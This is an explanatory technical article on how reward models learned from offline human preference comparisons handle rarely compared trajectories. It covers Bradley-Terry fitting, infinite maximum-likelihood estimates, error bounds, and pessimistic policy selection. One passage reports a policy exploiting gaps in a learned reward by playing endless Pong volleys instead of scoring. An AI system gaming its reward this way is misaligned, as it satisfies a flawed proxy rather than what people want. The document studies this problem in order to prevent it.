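# Uncertainty in reward models learned from offline human preferences, and why rarely compared trajectories are unreliable

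## How a reward is learned from recorded comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward that captures what people want. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead shows people pairs of recorded behaviours, asks which is better, and fits a function, called the reward model, to their answers. In the offline version, no recordings or answers can be added during training. Some behaviours appear in hundreds of comparisons and others in only one or two, but the usual fitting method gives each a single number without indicating how much evidence supports it.

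In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

### A short noisy route and a long safe one

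*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy example that introduces most of the vocabulary. A simulated robot moves on a grid with walls, a starting cell and a goal. A short route to the goal crosses a patch where each move the robot chooses has a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a random one. A longer route avoids the patch.

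At each step the robot is in a state (its cell) and takes an action (up, down, left or right). A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a piece of it, such as eight consecutive steps. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In the example, one policy directs the robot toward the short route and another toward the long one. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which the robot must do within 50 steps, and 0 for everything else. A preference learner has no access to this reward and learns only from which of two recordings was preferred.

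Researchers ask for comparisons, even though scores would carry more information, mostly because people are bad at giving scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, and their contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. Comparisons also had an advantage unrelated to human consistency. When a computer supplied the answers, reward models fitted to comparisons did much better on the simulated robot tasks than models fitted to the true total rewards, probably because reward sizes vary so much in those tasks. On Atari, neither kind was consistently better.

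### From preferences to rewards

Write $r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward of one step and $R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ for the total over a trajectory or segment $\tau$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

$e^{R(\tau)}$ is the trajectory's strength. If two trajectories have equal total reward, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If the totals differ by 1, the higher one is preferred with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 2, with probability 0.88. Xu and colleagues simulated the human judge in their grid so that the short route won 60% of the time, which corresponds to strengths in the ratio 3 to 2, or a reward gap of about 0.41. Reward models for language models use the same formula,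 with $\tau$ as a prompt and its response, and usually score the response as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the canonical implementation.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters $\phi$ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. In practice one minimises the negative log-likelihood over the dataset $D$, where $\tau^+$ is the winner of a pair and $\tau^-$ the loser:

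$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)\in D}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\phi(\tau^+)-R_\phi(\tau^-))}}$$

When the model gives both trajectories in a pair the same reward, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. The pair adds 0.13 if the model gives the preferred trajectory a reward 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it gives it a reward 2 lower. The rewards that minimise the total loss over all pairs are the maximum likelihood estimate.

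The formula is a debatable assumption about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which it holds exactly: each response has a fixed true reward, each annotator sees that reward through a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object to judging a segment by the sum of its rewards. A car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet can have a higher total than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, though most people would prefer the escape. Their alternative, in which people judge how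 far a segment falls short of the best available decisions, predicted the human choices they collected better than the sum did, but nearly all the work on uncertainty still uses the sum.

### What the comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference $R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)$. Adding 100 to every trajectory's total reward changes no predicted preference, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point. The ambiguity is greater for language models because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that each prompt then has its own arbitrary zero point.

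Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that when all episodes have the same length, shifting every total by the same amount does not harm policy training, because the ranking of policies stays the same. Knox and colleagues show that a shift can do harm when episode lengths vary. Adding a constant to the reward of every step cancels out between two segments of equal length, so comparisons of such segments cannot reveal it. But if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, adding 2 to each step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general rule that ambiguity which remains even with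 infinite data is harmless when every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in use.

The reward scale needs a convention for its zero point. Xu and colleagues make the trajectory rewards average to 0, so a trajectory with average reward has strength 1. A trajectory's strength is then its odds of beating the average one, and its reward is the logarithm of those odds. For example, a trajectory with strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating the average one.

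Learning how a segment's total reward divides among its steps is harder. One label on an eight-step segment gives information about the sum of eight rewards, but not about any one of them. Within each segment, the loss has the same derivative with respect to every step's reward, so it pushes all the rewards in the winning segment up equally and all those in the losing segment down equally. The model learns different rewards for different steps only because those steps, or steps the network represents similarly, also occur in other segments with other results.

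*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots learned rewards for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The standard model's rewards were almost flat within each segment, whereas the true reward was not. A transformer-based model's rewards varied more but were still far from the true ones. The equal treatment of steps seems to explain the flat rewards better than Gao and colleagues' account, in which the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one's total is ahead. The gradient that separates them actually shrinks gradually, from 0.5 at a tie to about 0.05 at a lead of 3. With 100 labels, policies trained on the standard rewards closed the box 1.6% of the time. Weighting the steps by their resemblance to one expert demonstration raised this to 46.8%, although the demonstration is additional information.

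*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) argues that rewards assigned to the wrong steps also fail to generalise outside the preference dataset. Ren and Xie show how losing per-step rewards affects the amount of data needed. When each recording carries one noisy total instead of a reward at every step, the number of trajectories needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows with the horizon $H$ (the number of steps) as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$; the known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case has deterministic transitions and good coverage, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from combining many rewards into one label. For preferences, they prove an upper bound with the same leading growth, up to constants that depend on the comparison model.

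### Two stages on one dataset

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) set out the offline procedure in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. First, a person compares segments cut from existing recordings, and a reward model learns from the answers. Then an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the same recordings, using the learned reward in place of the true one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes how the reward model labels every recorded transition, including the many that no person judged, before an off-the-shelf algorithm trains the policy.

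Offline learning does not run the new policy, either in the world or in a simulator, which makes it attractive where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. Shin and colleagues still let their algorithm choose which recorded pairs a person compares. In a strictly offline preference dataset, the labels are fixed as well, so no new comparisons can be collected to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

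Christiano and colleagues normally kept asking for comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. When they instead fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training, it captured part of the task, and the policy exploited the gaps. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repeating volleys. That agent could still gather new experience by playing the game. A fully offline learner gets neither new labels nor new experience, so where it has few recordings, it may have little information about a behaviour's reward or its consequences.

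### Why some trajectories get few comparisons

Drawing pairs uniformly at random spreads the comparisons evenly over recordings, but not over distinct behaviours. In the two-route example, suppose each policy supplies 500 recordings and a person judges 5,000 pairs of them, so that each recording appears about ten times. If the safe policy takes exactly the same path every time, that path appears about 5,000 times, while a detour that the noise produced once appears about ten times.

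Xu and colleagues built their Gridworld datasets in this way, with 500 trajectories per policy and 5,000 comparisons, except that the judge compared eight-step segments. They then counted how often each segment appeared in three grid layouts.

| Layout | Minimum | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 94 | 1,277 |
| Gridworld 2 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 225 | 1,011 |
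| Gridworld 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 166 | 617 |

In Gridworld 1, a single segment filled 1,277 of the 10,000 places in the comparisons, about one in eight. Counts for most segments varied much less, with the 10% and 90% quantiles differing by a factor of less than four. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from a small group of segments that were compared very often, while most segments were compared only a handful of times.

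Noise in the environment is one of several sources of variety. Xu and colleagues also mention a risk-seeking operator who steers a robot into unfamiliar places and, for language models, harmful sentences, which are rare in the training data. Labels can also be spread unevenly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' irregular pace had concentrated labels in narrow parts of the state space.

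Counting works on a grid because a robot can repeat exactly the same trajectory. With continuous positions and velocities, or with text, almost no trajectory or response appears twice. According to Sun and colleagues, each response in typical language-model data appears in only one comparison, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. A public arena that ranks whole language models easily meets that condition, because its 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. A reward model for single responses has too few comparisons to meet it, and works only because it computes the score from features that many responses share, so what it learns about one polite refusal also applies to others.

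Every response in such a dataset appears in few comparisons, so a trajectory counts as under-sampled only when its close relatives also appear in few. Xu and colleagues rely on the same idea in their continuous tasks, where they could not count directly and argue instead that recordings from the noisy region lie further apart. A weakness of this definition is that closeness depends on the network's internal features. Two responses that look alike to a reader may be far apart in those features, and two that look different may be close.

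### Two kinds of uncertainty

Too little data causes epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain however much data one collected, such as the random moves on the noisy patch or the disagreement between two raters who want different things from the same answer. If raters compare two responses 1,000 times and split 600 to 400, their disagreement is lasting, but the reward gap is known quite precisely. A split of 3 to 2 gives the same estimate of the gap, 0.41, from only five comparisons, so that estimate is much less certain.

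In the two-route example, the random moves cause both kinds of uncertainty. They make the outcome of the short route variable, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and they scatter its recordings into many rarely compared trajectories, which creates epistemic uncertainty. A policy that learns to take the long route may be responding to either. A Bradley-Terry probability does not distinguish the two, because a prediction of 0.5 can come from a thousand evenly split comparisons or from a pair the model has learned nothing about.

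## Mathematical analysis: what maximum likelihood does with a rarely compared trajectory

Suppose a trajectory appears in a single comparison and wins it. Suppose also that the reward model is a table with one number per trajectory, so what it learns about one trajectory doesn't affect the others. The comparison adds 0.007 to the loss if the winner's reward is 5 higher than the loser's, and 0.00005 if it is 10 higher. The loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so no finite reward minimises it, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the winner's reward is infinite.

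### When a finite estimate exists

Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 worked out exactly when this happens. Their condition can be stated using a graph with a point for each trajectory and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Finite and unique estimates exist if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning one can get from any trajectory to any other by following the arrows. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to reason with. However one splits the trajectories into two groups, each group must contain a trajectory that has beaten one in the other group.

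Suppose no trajectory in group B ever beat one in group A. Adding the same amount to every reward in A leaves predictions within each group unchanged and makes every win of A over B more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as that amount grows. If the groups were never compared, the likelihood stays the same, and any gap between them fits equally well. But if each group has beaten the other at least once, an unlimited gap would push the probability of an observed result to zero, which keeps the estimates finite.

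An undefeated trajectory breaks the condition by itself, because it forms a group of one that no outside trajectory has beaten. Larger groups can break it too. For example, two rare detours might each beat the other once and both beat the common path. Each detour has then lost only to the other, so maximum likelihood gives both infinite rewards.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a way of computing the estimates that makes the failure easy to see. Write $\pi_i$ for the strength of trajectory $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. Starting from any positive strengths, one repeatedly replaces each of them by

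$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\dfrac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,\dfrac{1}{\pi_i+\pi_j}}$$

The numerator contains only the wins of $i$, with more weight on wins over strong opponents, and the denominator contains only its losses, with more weight on losses to weak opponents. If $i$ has won every comparison, the denominator is zero and its strength becomes infinite in one step. If it has lost every comparison, the numerator is zero, so its strength becomes zero and its reward, the logarithm of the strength, is minus infinity.

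Zermelo's older procedure approaches the same values but never reaches the infinite one. For a trajectory with one win over an opponent whose strength stays at 1, each round adds 1 to the strength, giving 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Stopping after 50 rounds would give a reward of about 3.9, which would depend almost entirely on when the computation stopped rather than on the trajectory.

Real datasets easily fail the condition. Yan analyses the 2008 National Football League season, in which each of the 32 teams met only 13 of the others. The Detroit Lions won no games, which was enough to make the data fail the condition. In the first Gridworld layout of Xu and colleagues, a tenth of the segments appear three times or fewer. A segment that is as good as its three opponents has a one in four chance of winning or losing all three comparisons, whereas with 11 comparisons the chance of winning or losing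 them all is about one in a thousand. In typical language-model data, each response appears in only one comparison and so is either undefeated or winless. If each response were given a separate score, every estimated score would be infinite.

When the comparisons only just meet the condition for finite estimates, changing one outcome can change an estimate greatly. A trajectory with three wins and one loss against average opponents has an estimated reward of 1.1, but if it had won the fourth comparison too, the estimate would be infinite. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) argues more generally that methods that give every item its own score overfit when comparisons are few, so that small changes in the outcomes rearrange the ranking.

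### A flat prior on the reward scale

Newman attributes the divergence to an implicit assumption that all rewards are equally probable before any comparison. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with this flat prior, which puts almost all of its weight on enormous values when the scale is unlimited.

For example, a uniform prior between −1,000 and 1,000 places only 0.5% of its probability between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the odds that a trajectory is preferred to the average one are more than 148 to 1, either for or against. Widening the prior shrinks the 0.5% towards zero. A wide uniform prior over rewards therefore amounts to near certainty that any comparison with an average trajectory has an almost certain outcome.

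The prior hardly matters when a trajectory has many mixed results, because even one win and one loss rule out extreme rewards at both ends. A single win rules out only very low rewards. The probability of that win approaches 1 as the reward rises, so all very high rewards fit about equally well. Under a flat prior, reporting the posterior mean instead of the maximum doesn't help, because the area under the likelihood curve is infinite and the mean doesn't exist. The prior therefore has to change, and Newman replaces the flat one with a logistic distribution centred on zero.

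### One label against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the divergence leads to a bad decision. Three options have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

Option 1 should win about 731 of the thousand comparisons with option 2, which gives a good estimate of the reward gap of 1. It has the same 0.73 probability of winning its single comparison with option 3. If it wins, the estimated reward of option 3 is minus infinity. This is badly wrong, since options 2 and 3 have the same true reward, but it doesn't change which option ranks best. If option 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, its estimated reward is infinitely higher than that of option 1, and a policy trained to maximise estimated reward chooses the worthless option 3 every time.

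This can happen without any rater making an unusual mistake, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer the lower-reward option at exactly this rate. Another million comparisons between options 1 and 2 would not help, because only one label connects option 3 to the rest of the data.

Zhu and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the maximum likelihood rewards have an arbitrarily larger expected loss on new comparisons than the true rewards. In their construction, each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$, and between options 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that option 3 appears exactly once is $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is more than 0.36. Multiplying this by the probability of the misleading label, which is at least 0.26,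 gives the 0.09 bound. They also prove, as a corollary, that choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses the whole reward of 1 with the same probability.

The figure of 0.09 is too low for the loss. If option 3 loses its only comparison, the fitted model gives it zero probability of beating option 1, but it actually wins 27% of the time. The expected loss is then infinite too, so the figure could be at least 0.36. The expected loss can be infinite without the misleading label, although the bad decision requires it.

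The theorem is consistent with the standard result, which Zhu and colleagues also state, that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. Convergence assumes that the chance of drawing each pair stays the same as the data grow. If option 3 has a one in a thousand chance of being in a comparison, it appears about once in the first thousand comparisons and about a thousand times in the first million, so its estimate converges. In the theorem, the chance is chosen after $n$ is known, so option 3 appears about once however large the dataset is, and its estimate stays unreliable.

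How a real preference dataset grows determines which of these describes it. If people keep judging the same 500 recordings, each recording collects more comparisons. If the new comparisons are of new recordings or new prompts, the number of comparisons per trajectory stays the same, and a dataset ten times larger has ten times as many poorly known trajectories. Language-model datasets normally grow in the second way. Zhu and colleagues say their construction models data in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of unknowns.

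### The size of a finite error

Most trajectories that have both won and lost get finite estimates, and the question becomes how far off these are. Consider one trajectory that has been in $n$ comparisons with an opponent whose reward is known, and let $p$ be the true probability that the opponent wins. The information about the reward gap, which is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, is $n\,p(1-p)$. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is approximately

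$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For the gap in the three-option example, $p$ is 0.73 and each comparison contributes 0.197 units of information.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Chance that one side wins them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.23 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | negligible |

The true gap is 1. After a thousand comparisons, the estimate is within about 0.1 of that, and after four, the typical error is larger than the gap.

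The formula also understates the uncertainty in small samples. With four comparisons, the estimate can only be minus infinity, −1.1, 0, 1.1 or plus infinity. It is infinite in 29% of cases, so a standard error of 1.1 describes its uncertainty poorly.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, extend the calculation to many items whose rewards are all unknown. They prove that the error in an item's estimate is approximately its number of wins minus its expected number of wins, divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over its comparisons. Their theorem requires that the rewards lie in a bounded range and that the number of opponents per item grows somewhat faster than the logarithm of the number of items. So it justifies error bars for items with many comparisons, but gives no guarantee for a trajectory with three or four, where error bars would be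 most useful.

Precision depends on a trajectory's opponents as well as the number of comparisons, because $p(1-p)$ varies with the opponent. It is 0.25 between equals but 0.0099 against an opponent that wins 99% of the time, so the second case needs about 25 times as many comparisons for the same precision. When a trajectory has been compared only with much better ones, the data show that it is bad but give little information about how bad. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error becomes infinite if the true rewards can be arbitrarily large.

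### Errors add up along chains

Two trajectories that were never compared with each other can still be ranked through comparisons with other trajectories. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) treats each compared pair as a wire in an electrical circuit. The wire's conductance is the pair's information, $n\,p(1-p)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other. The effective resistance between two trajectories is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of their reward gap can have, and maximum likelihood comes close to it with enough data. Variances add along a chain of comparisons, and information adds across separate chains.

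Suppose A and B have been compared a thousand times, and B and C four times, all with $p=0.73$. The variance of the estimated gap between A and C is 0.005 plus 1.27, so the standard error is 1.13. Almost all of this error comes from the four comparisons of B and C, and the thousand comparisons of A and B can do almost nothing to reduce it. A long chain makes the estimate less precise even when every link has many comparisons. If two trajectories are joined by ten links of 100 comparisons each, all between equally preferred trajectories, the standard error is 0.63. Comparing the two directly a thousand times would give 0.06.

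Shah and colleagues treat the whole graph at once with its Laplacian, a matrix $L$ built from the share of the comparisons that each pair receives. Let $v$ be a list of errors, one for each trajectory. Then

$$v^\top L v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(a,b)}(v_a-v_b)^2$$

where the sum runs over all $n$ comparisons. If $v^\top L v$ is small, the errors are nearly equal within almost every compared pair, so the comparisons can hardly detect them. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $L$ measures the pattern of errors that is hardest to detect.

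With $d$ items, the best achievable total squared error is of order $d^2/n$. Maximum likelihood achieves it when every item is compared with every other, and also when every item is compared with one common item (a star). When each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, the worst-case error is at least of order $d^3/n$. The same lower bound holds when items are thoroughly compared within two groups but only one pair links the groups. A preference dataset could easily have this two-group structure. If a judge mostly compares short-route recordings with each other and long-route recordings with each other, the ranking within each route may be excellent while the choice between routes depends on a few labels.

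The eigenvalue also bears on whether a finite estimate exists. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a chain of comparisons between every two items isn't enough, since the wins must also run in both directions. It derives a sufficient condition for a graph of any shape, using the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix.

Shah and colleagues also show that error measured only on the kinds of pairs in the dataset, weighted by how often they occur, shrinks as $d/n$ whatever the shape of the graph. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source has the same weighting, so it can be high even when a reward model misjudges rarely compared options. In the three-option example, about one held-out comparison in a thousand would involve option 3, so a model that ranks it first would look almost as accurate as a perfect one.

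### Choosing the highest estimate

Maximum likelihood may score a rarely compared trajectory too high or too low, and the finite errors roughly cancel when averaged over many such trajectories. They don't cancel among the trajectories a trained policy selects, because training moves the policy towards the highest scores. The policy finds trajectories that were scored too high and passes over those scored too low. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

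In a simple example, one good option has true reward 1, ten worthless options have true reward 0, and each worthless option is compared only with the good one. The options stay the same while the number of comparisons varies. With one comparison each, the chance that at least one worthless option gets a higher score than the good one is 96%. With four each, a worthless option must win at least three to score higher, which happens only 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 47%. With 100 each, that chance falls below one in 100,000.

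The number of rarely compared options matters as much as their individual errors. With a hundred worthless options and four comparisons each, a wrong choice is almost certain. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the probability of failure also approaches 1 as options are added. In their simulations with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, the maximum likelihood rewards did worse on new comparisons as training went on. Policies that followed those rewards closely lost true reward, although the plot of policy reward comes from a single random run.

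Underestimating a trajectory's reward is also harmful. If the best trajectory in the dataset was compared once and lost, its score is minus infinity and the policy will avoid it. This leaves the policy with the next best trajectory, whereas an overestimate can lead it to an arbitrarily bad one.

### What changes with a neural network

In practice, the reward model is a neural network that works from shared features instead of a table. Its scores are always finite, but the likelihood may still have no finite maximum. In the simplest case, the reward is $r(\tau)=w\cdot f(\tau)$, with fixed features $f$ and adjustable weights $w$. If some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights doubles every reward difference and lowers the loss, and this can be repeated without limit. When every trajectory has its own feature, the condition for a finite maximum reduces to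 strong connection. Large networks can usually fit all their training labels, so the ordinary loss has no minimum for them either. The same divergence affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The scores stay finite because of how people train the network. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. In the simplest version, the lead $g$ in a single comparison is itself the weight, and training minimises $\log(1+e^{-g})+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$. The fitted lead is 1.6 with $\lambda=0.1$, 3.4 with 0.01 and 5.2 with 0.001, although the evidence is one label in all three cases. Taken at face value, these leads imply that the winner has an 84%, 97% or 99.5% chance of winning a rematch, depending on a setting that the engineer probably chose for other reasons.

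Early stopping works by ending training before the reward gap diverges. Under gradient descent, the gap produced by a single comparison grows only with the logarithm of training time. With a step size of 1, it is about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000. Zhu and colleagues show that after one step on a table of rewards with equal starting values, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, that difference is roughly 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3 when the single label is misleading, so option 1 still correctly ranks first.

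A score of wins minus losses keeps rare options close to the starting value whether they are good or bad, so it is only partly a penalty on rarely seen options. An option that lost all ten of its comparisons scores −10 and ranks above one that lost 550 out of 1,000, which scores −100. The rule protects against rare options that look excellent, but it also overrates rare options that are terrible. If every common option is worse than average, a rare one can still come first.

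In their experiments with language models, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels generated by a larger reward model. With ordinary fitting, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to some options being compared more often than others. They propose iterative data smoothing, which gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions. The three-option example shows that imbalance alone can cause overfitting. The neural experiments are weaker evidence that it is the main cause, because a large network trained repeatedly on noisy labels will overfit even if the comparisons are balanced.

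Shared features change the meaning of a rare trajectory's score more than weight decay or early stopping does. For the linear reward above, with enough data and a suitable set of comparisons, the variance of a predicted gap is approximately

$$x^\top\Big(\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top\Big)^{-1}x$$

where $x$ is the difference in features between the two trajectories in question and the $x_k$ are the differences in the training pairs. A trajectory that nobody has ever compared can have a small variance, provided its features varied in many other comparisons. One with an unusual feature has a large variance, even if its remaining features are thoroughly familiar. This gives a more exact sense to the idea that a trajectory is under-sampled when its close relatives are.

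The formula covers only the error from having too few labels and assumes that the features are correct. Suppose the network represents a polite refusal and a polite but dangerous answer in nearly the same way, and the dataset contains thousands of comparisons with refusals and one with the dangerous answer. The calculated variance for the dangerous answer is tiny, because thousands of comparisons involved nearly the same features. Its score comes mostly from the refusals, and its own label has almost no influence. A network with different features, trained on the same comparisons, could give it a very different score.

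## Mathematical analysis: when reward errors spoil the policy, and what pessimism guarantees

An error in the reward model does no harm if the policy trained on it still chooses well. The model can misjudge hundreds of poor trajectories without harming the policy, as long as it ranks none of them first. On some standard benchmarks, policies still do well despite much worse reward errors. Judging whether an error matters therefore requires tracing its effect on the policy's choices.

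*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gave the first guarantees of this kind for offline preference learning. It assumes, as above, that the reward is linear in $d$ fixed features, $r(\tau)=\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$. For a language model, the features would be the inputs to the network's last layer, with all earlier layers frozen.

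### Errors shrink only where the comparisons vary

Write $x_i$ for the difference in features between the two trajectories of comparison $i$. The covariance matrix of the dataset is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top$$

For an error $v$ in the weights, $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared error that $v$ causes in the reward gaps of the recorded pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ are close to the true weights $\theta^*$ in this sense. Leaving out a small regularisation term, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

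$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$, the information in one comparison, over the allowed range of rewards. If reward gaps can reach 5, $1/\gamma$ is about 150.

The left side measures errors only on the kinds of pairs in the dataset. If no recorded pair differs in some feature, an error in that feature's weight adds nothing to the left side, so the bound doesn't limit it. If exactly one of the $n$ pairs differs in that feature, the weight's squared error enters with a factor of $1/n$. The squared right side also has a factor of $1/n$, so these factors cancel, and the bound on that weight is no tighter with a million comparisons than with a hundred.

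### A good option that nobody compared

An example with four options shows how this ruins a policy. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with option 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with option 1, one with option 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with option 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

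Option 4 is the best, although it appears in no comparison. The second weight is both its lead over option 3 and option 1's lead over option 2, and $n-1$ comparisons in the dataset measure it. Only one comparison, between options 2 and 3, gives any information about the first weight.

Option 2 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive instead of −1, which puts option 1 above option 4 and option 2 above option 3. A greedy policy, which always takes the option with the highest estimated reward, then picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.

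Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. One step of their proof assumes that $n$ is above 500, to keep the second weight near its true value. But the second weight hardly matters, because a positive first weight leads to option 1 or 2 almost regardless of the second. The expected loss is about 0.27.

They also simulated the problem with $n$ from 10 to 500, running each size 100 times. As $n$ grew, the covariance-weighted error of the fitted weights shrank, but the loss of the greedy policy did not. The loss of a pessimistic policy fitted to the same data did shrink.

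### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible reward

Pessimistic maximum likelihood starts from the ordinary estimate. It then collects all the weights that lie within the error bound around that estimate, which gives a confidence set. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set assign to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. With linear rewards the lowest value has a closed form:

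$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector under policy $\pi$, $f$ is the error bound, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and $v$ is a reference vector. The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty for moving in directions that the comparisons cover poorly.

In the four-option example, let $v$ be the features of option 3. The square root is then about 1 for option 4 and $\sqrt n$ for option 2. Multiplying it by $f$ gives a penalty that vanishes for option 4 as $n$ grows but stays constant for option 2. The policy takes option 3 until the comparisons establish that the second weight is positive, and then moves to option 4. Choosing option 3 loses only 0.1 in reward, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding options 1 and 2.

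The proof that this works in general is short. With high probability, the confidence set contains the true weights, so no policy's score is above its true value. The chosen policy is therefore truly worth at least its own score, which is at least the score of the best policy. Its loss can't be larger than the amount by which the scoring undervalues the best policy, and that amount depends only on how well the data measure the best policy. Zhu and colleagues obtain

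$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)}$$

The last factor is the coverage term. The bound still holds if the best policy, $\pi^*$, is replaced with any other policy, so the learned policy performs at least nearly as well as every policy that the dataset covers well.

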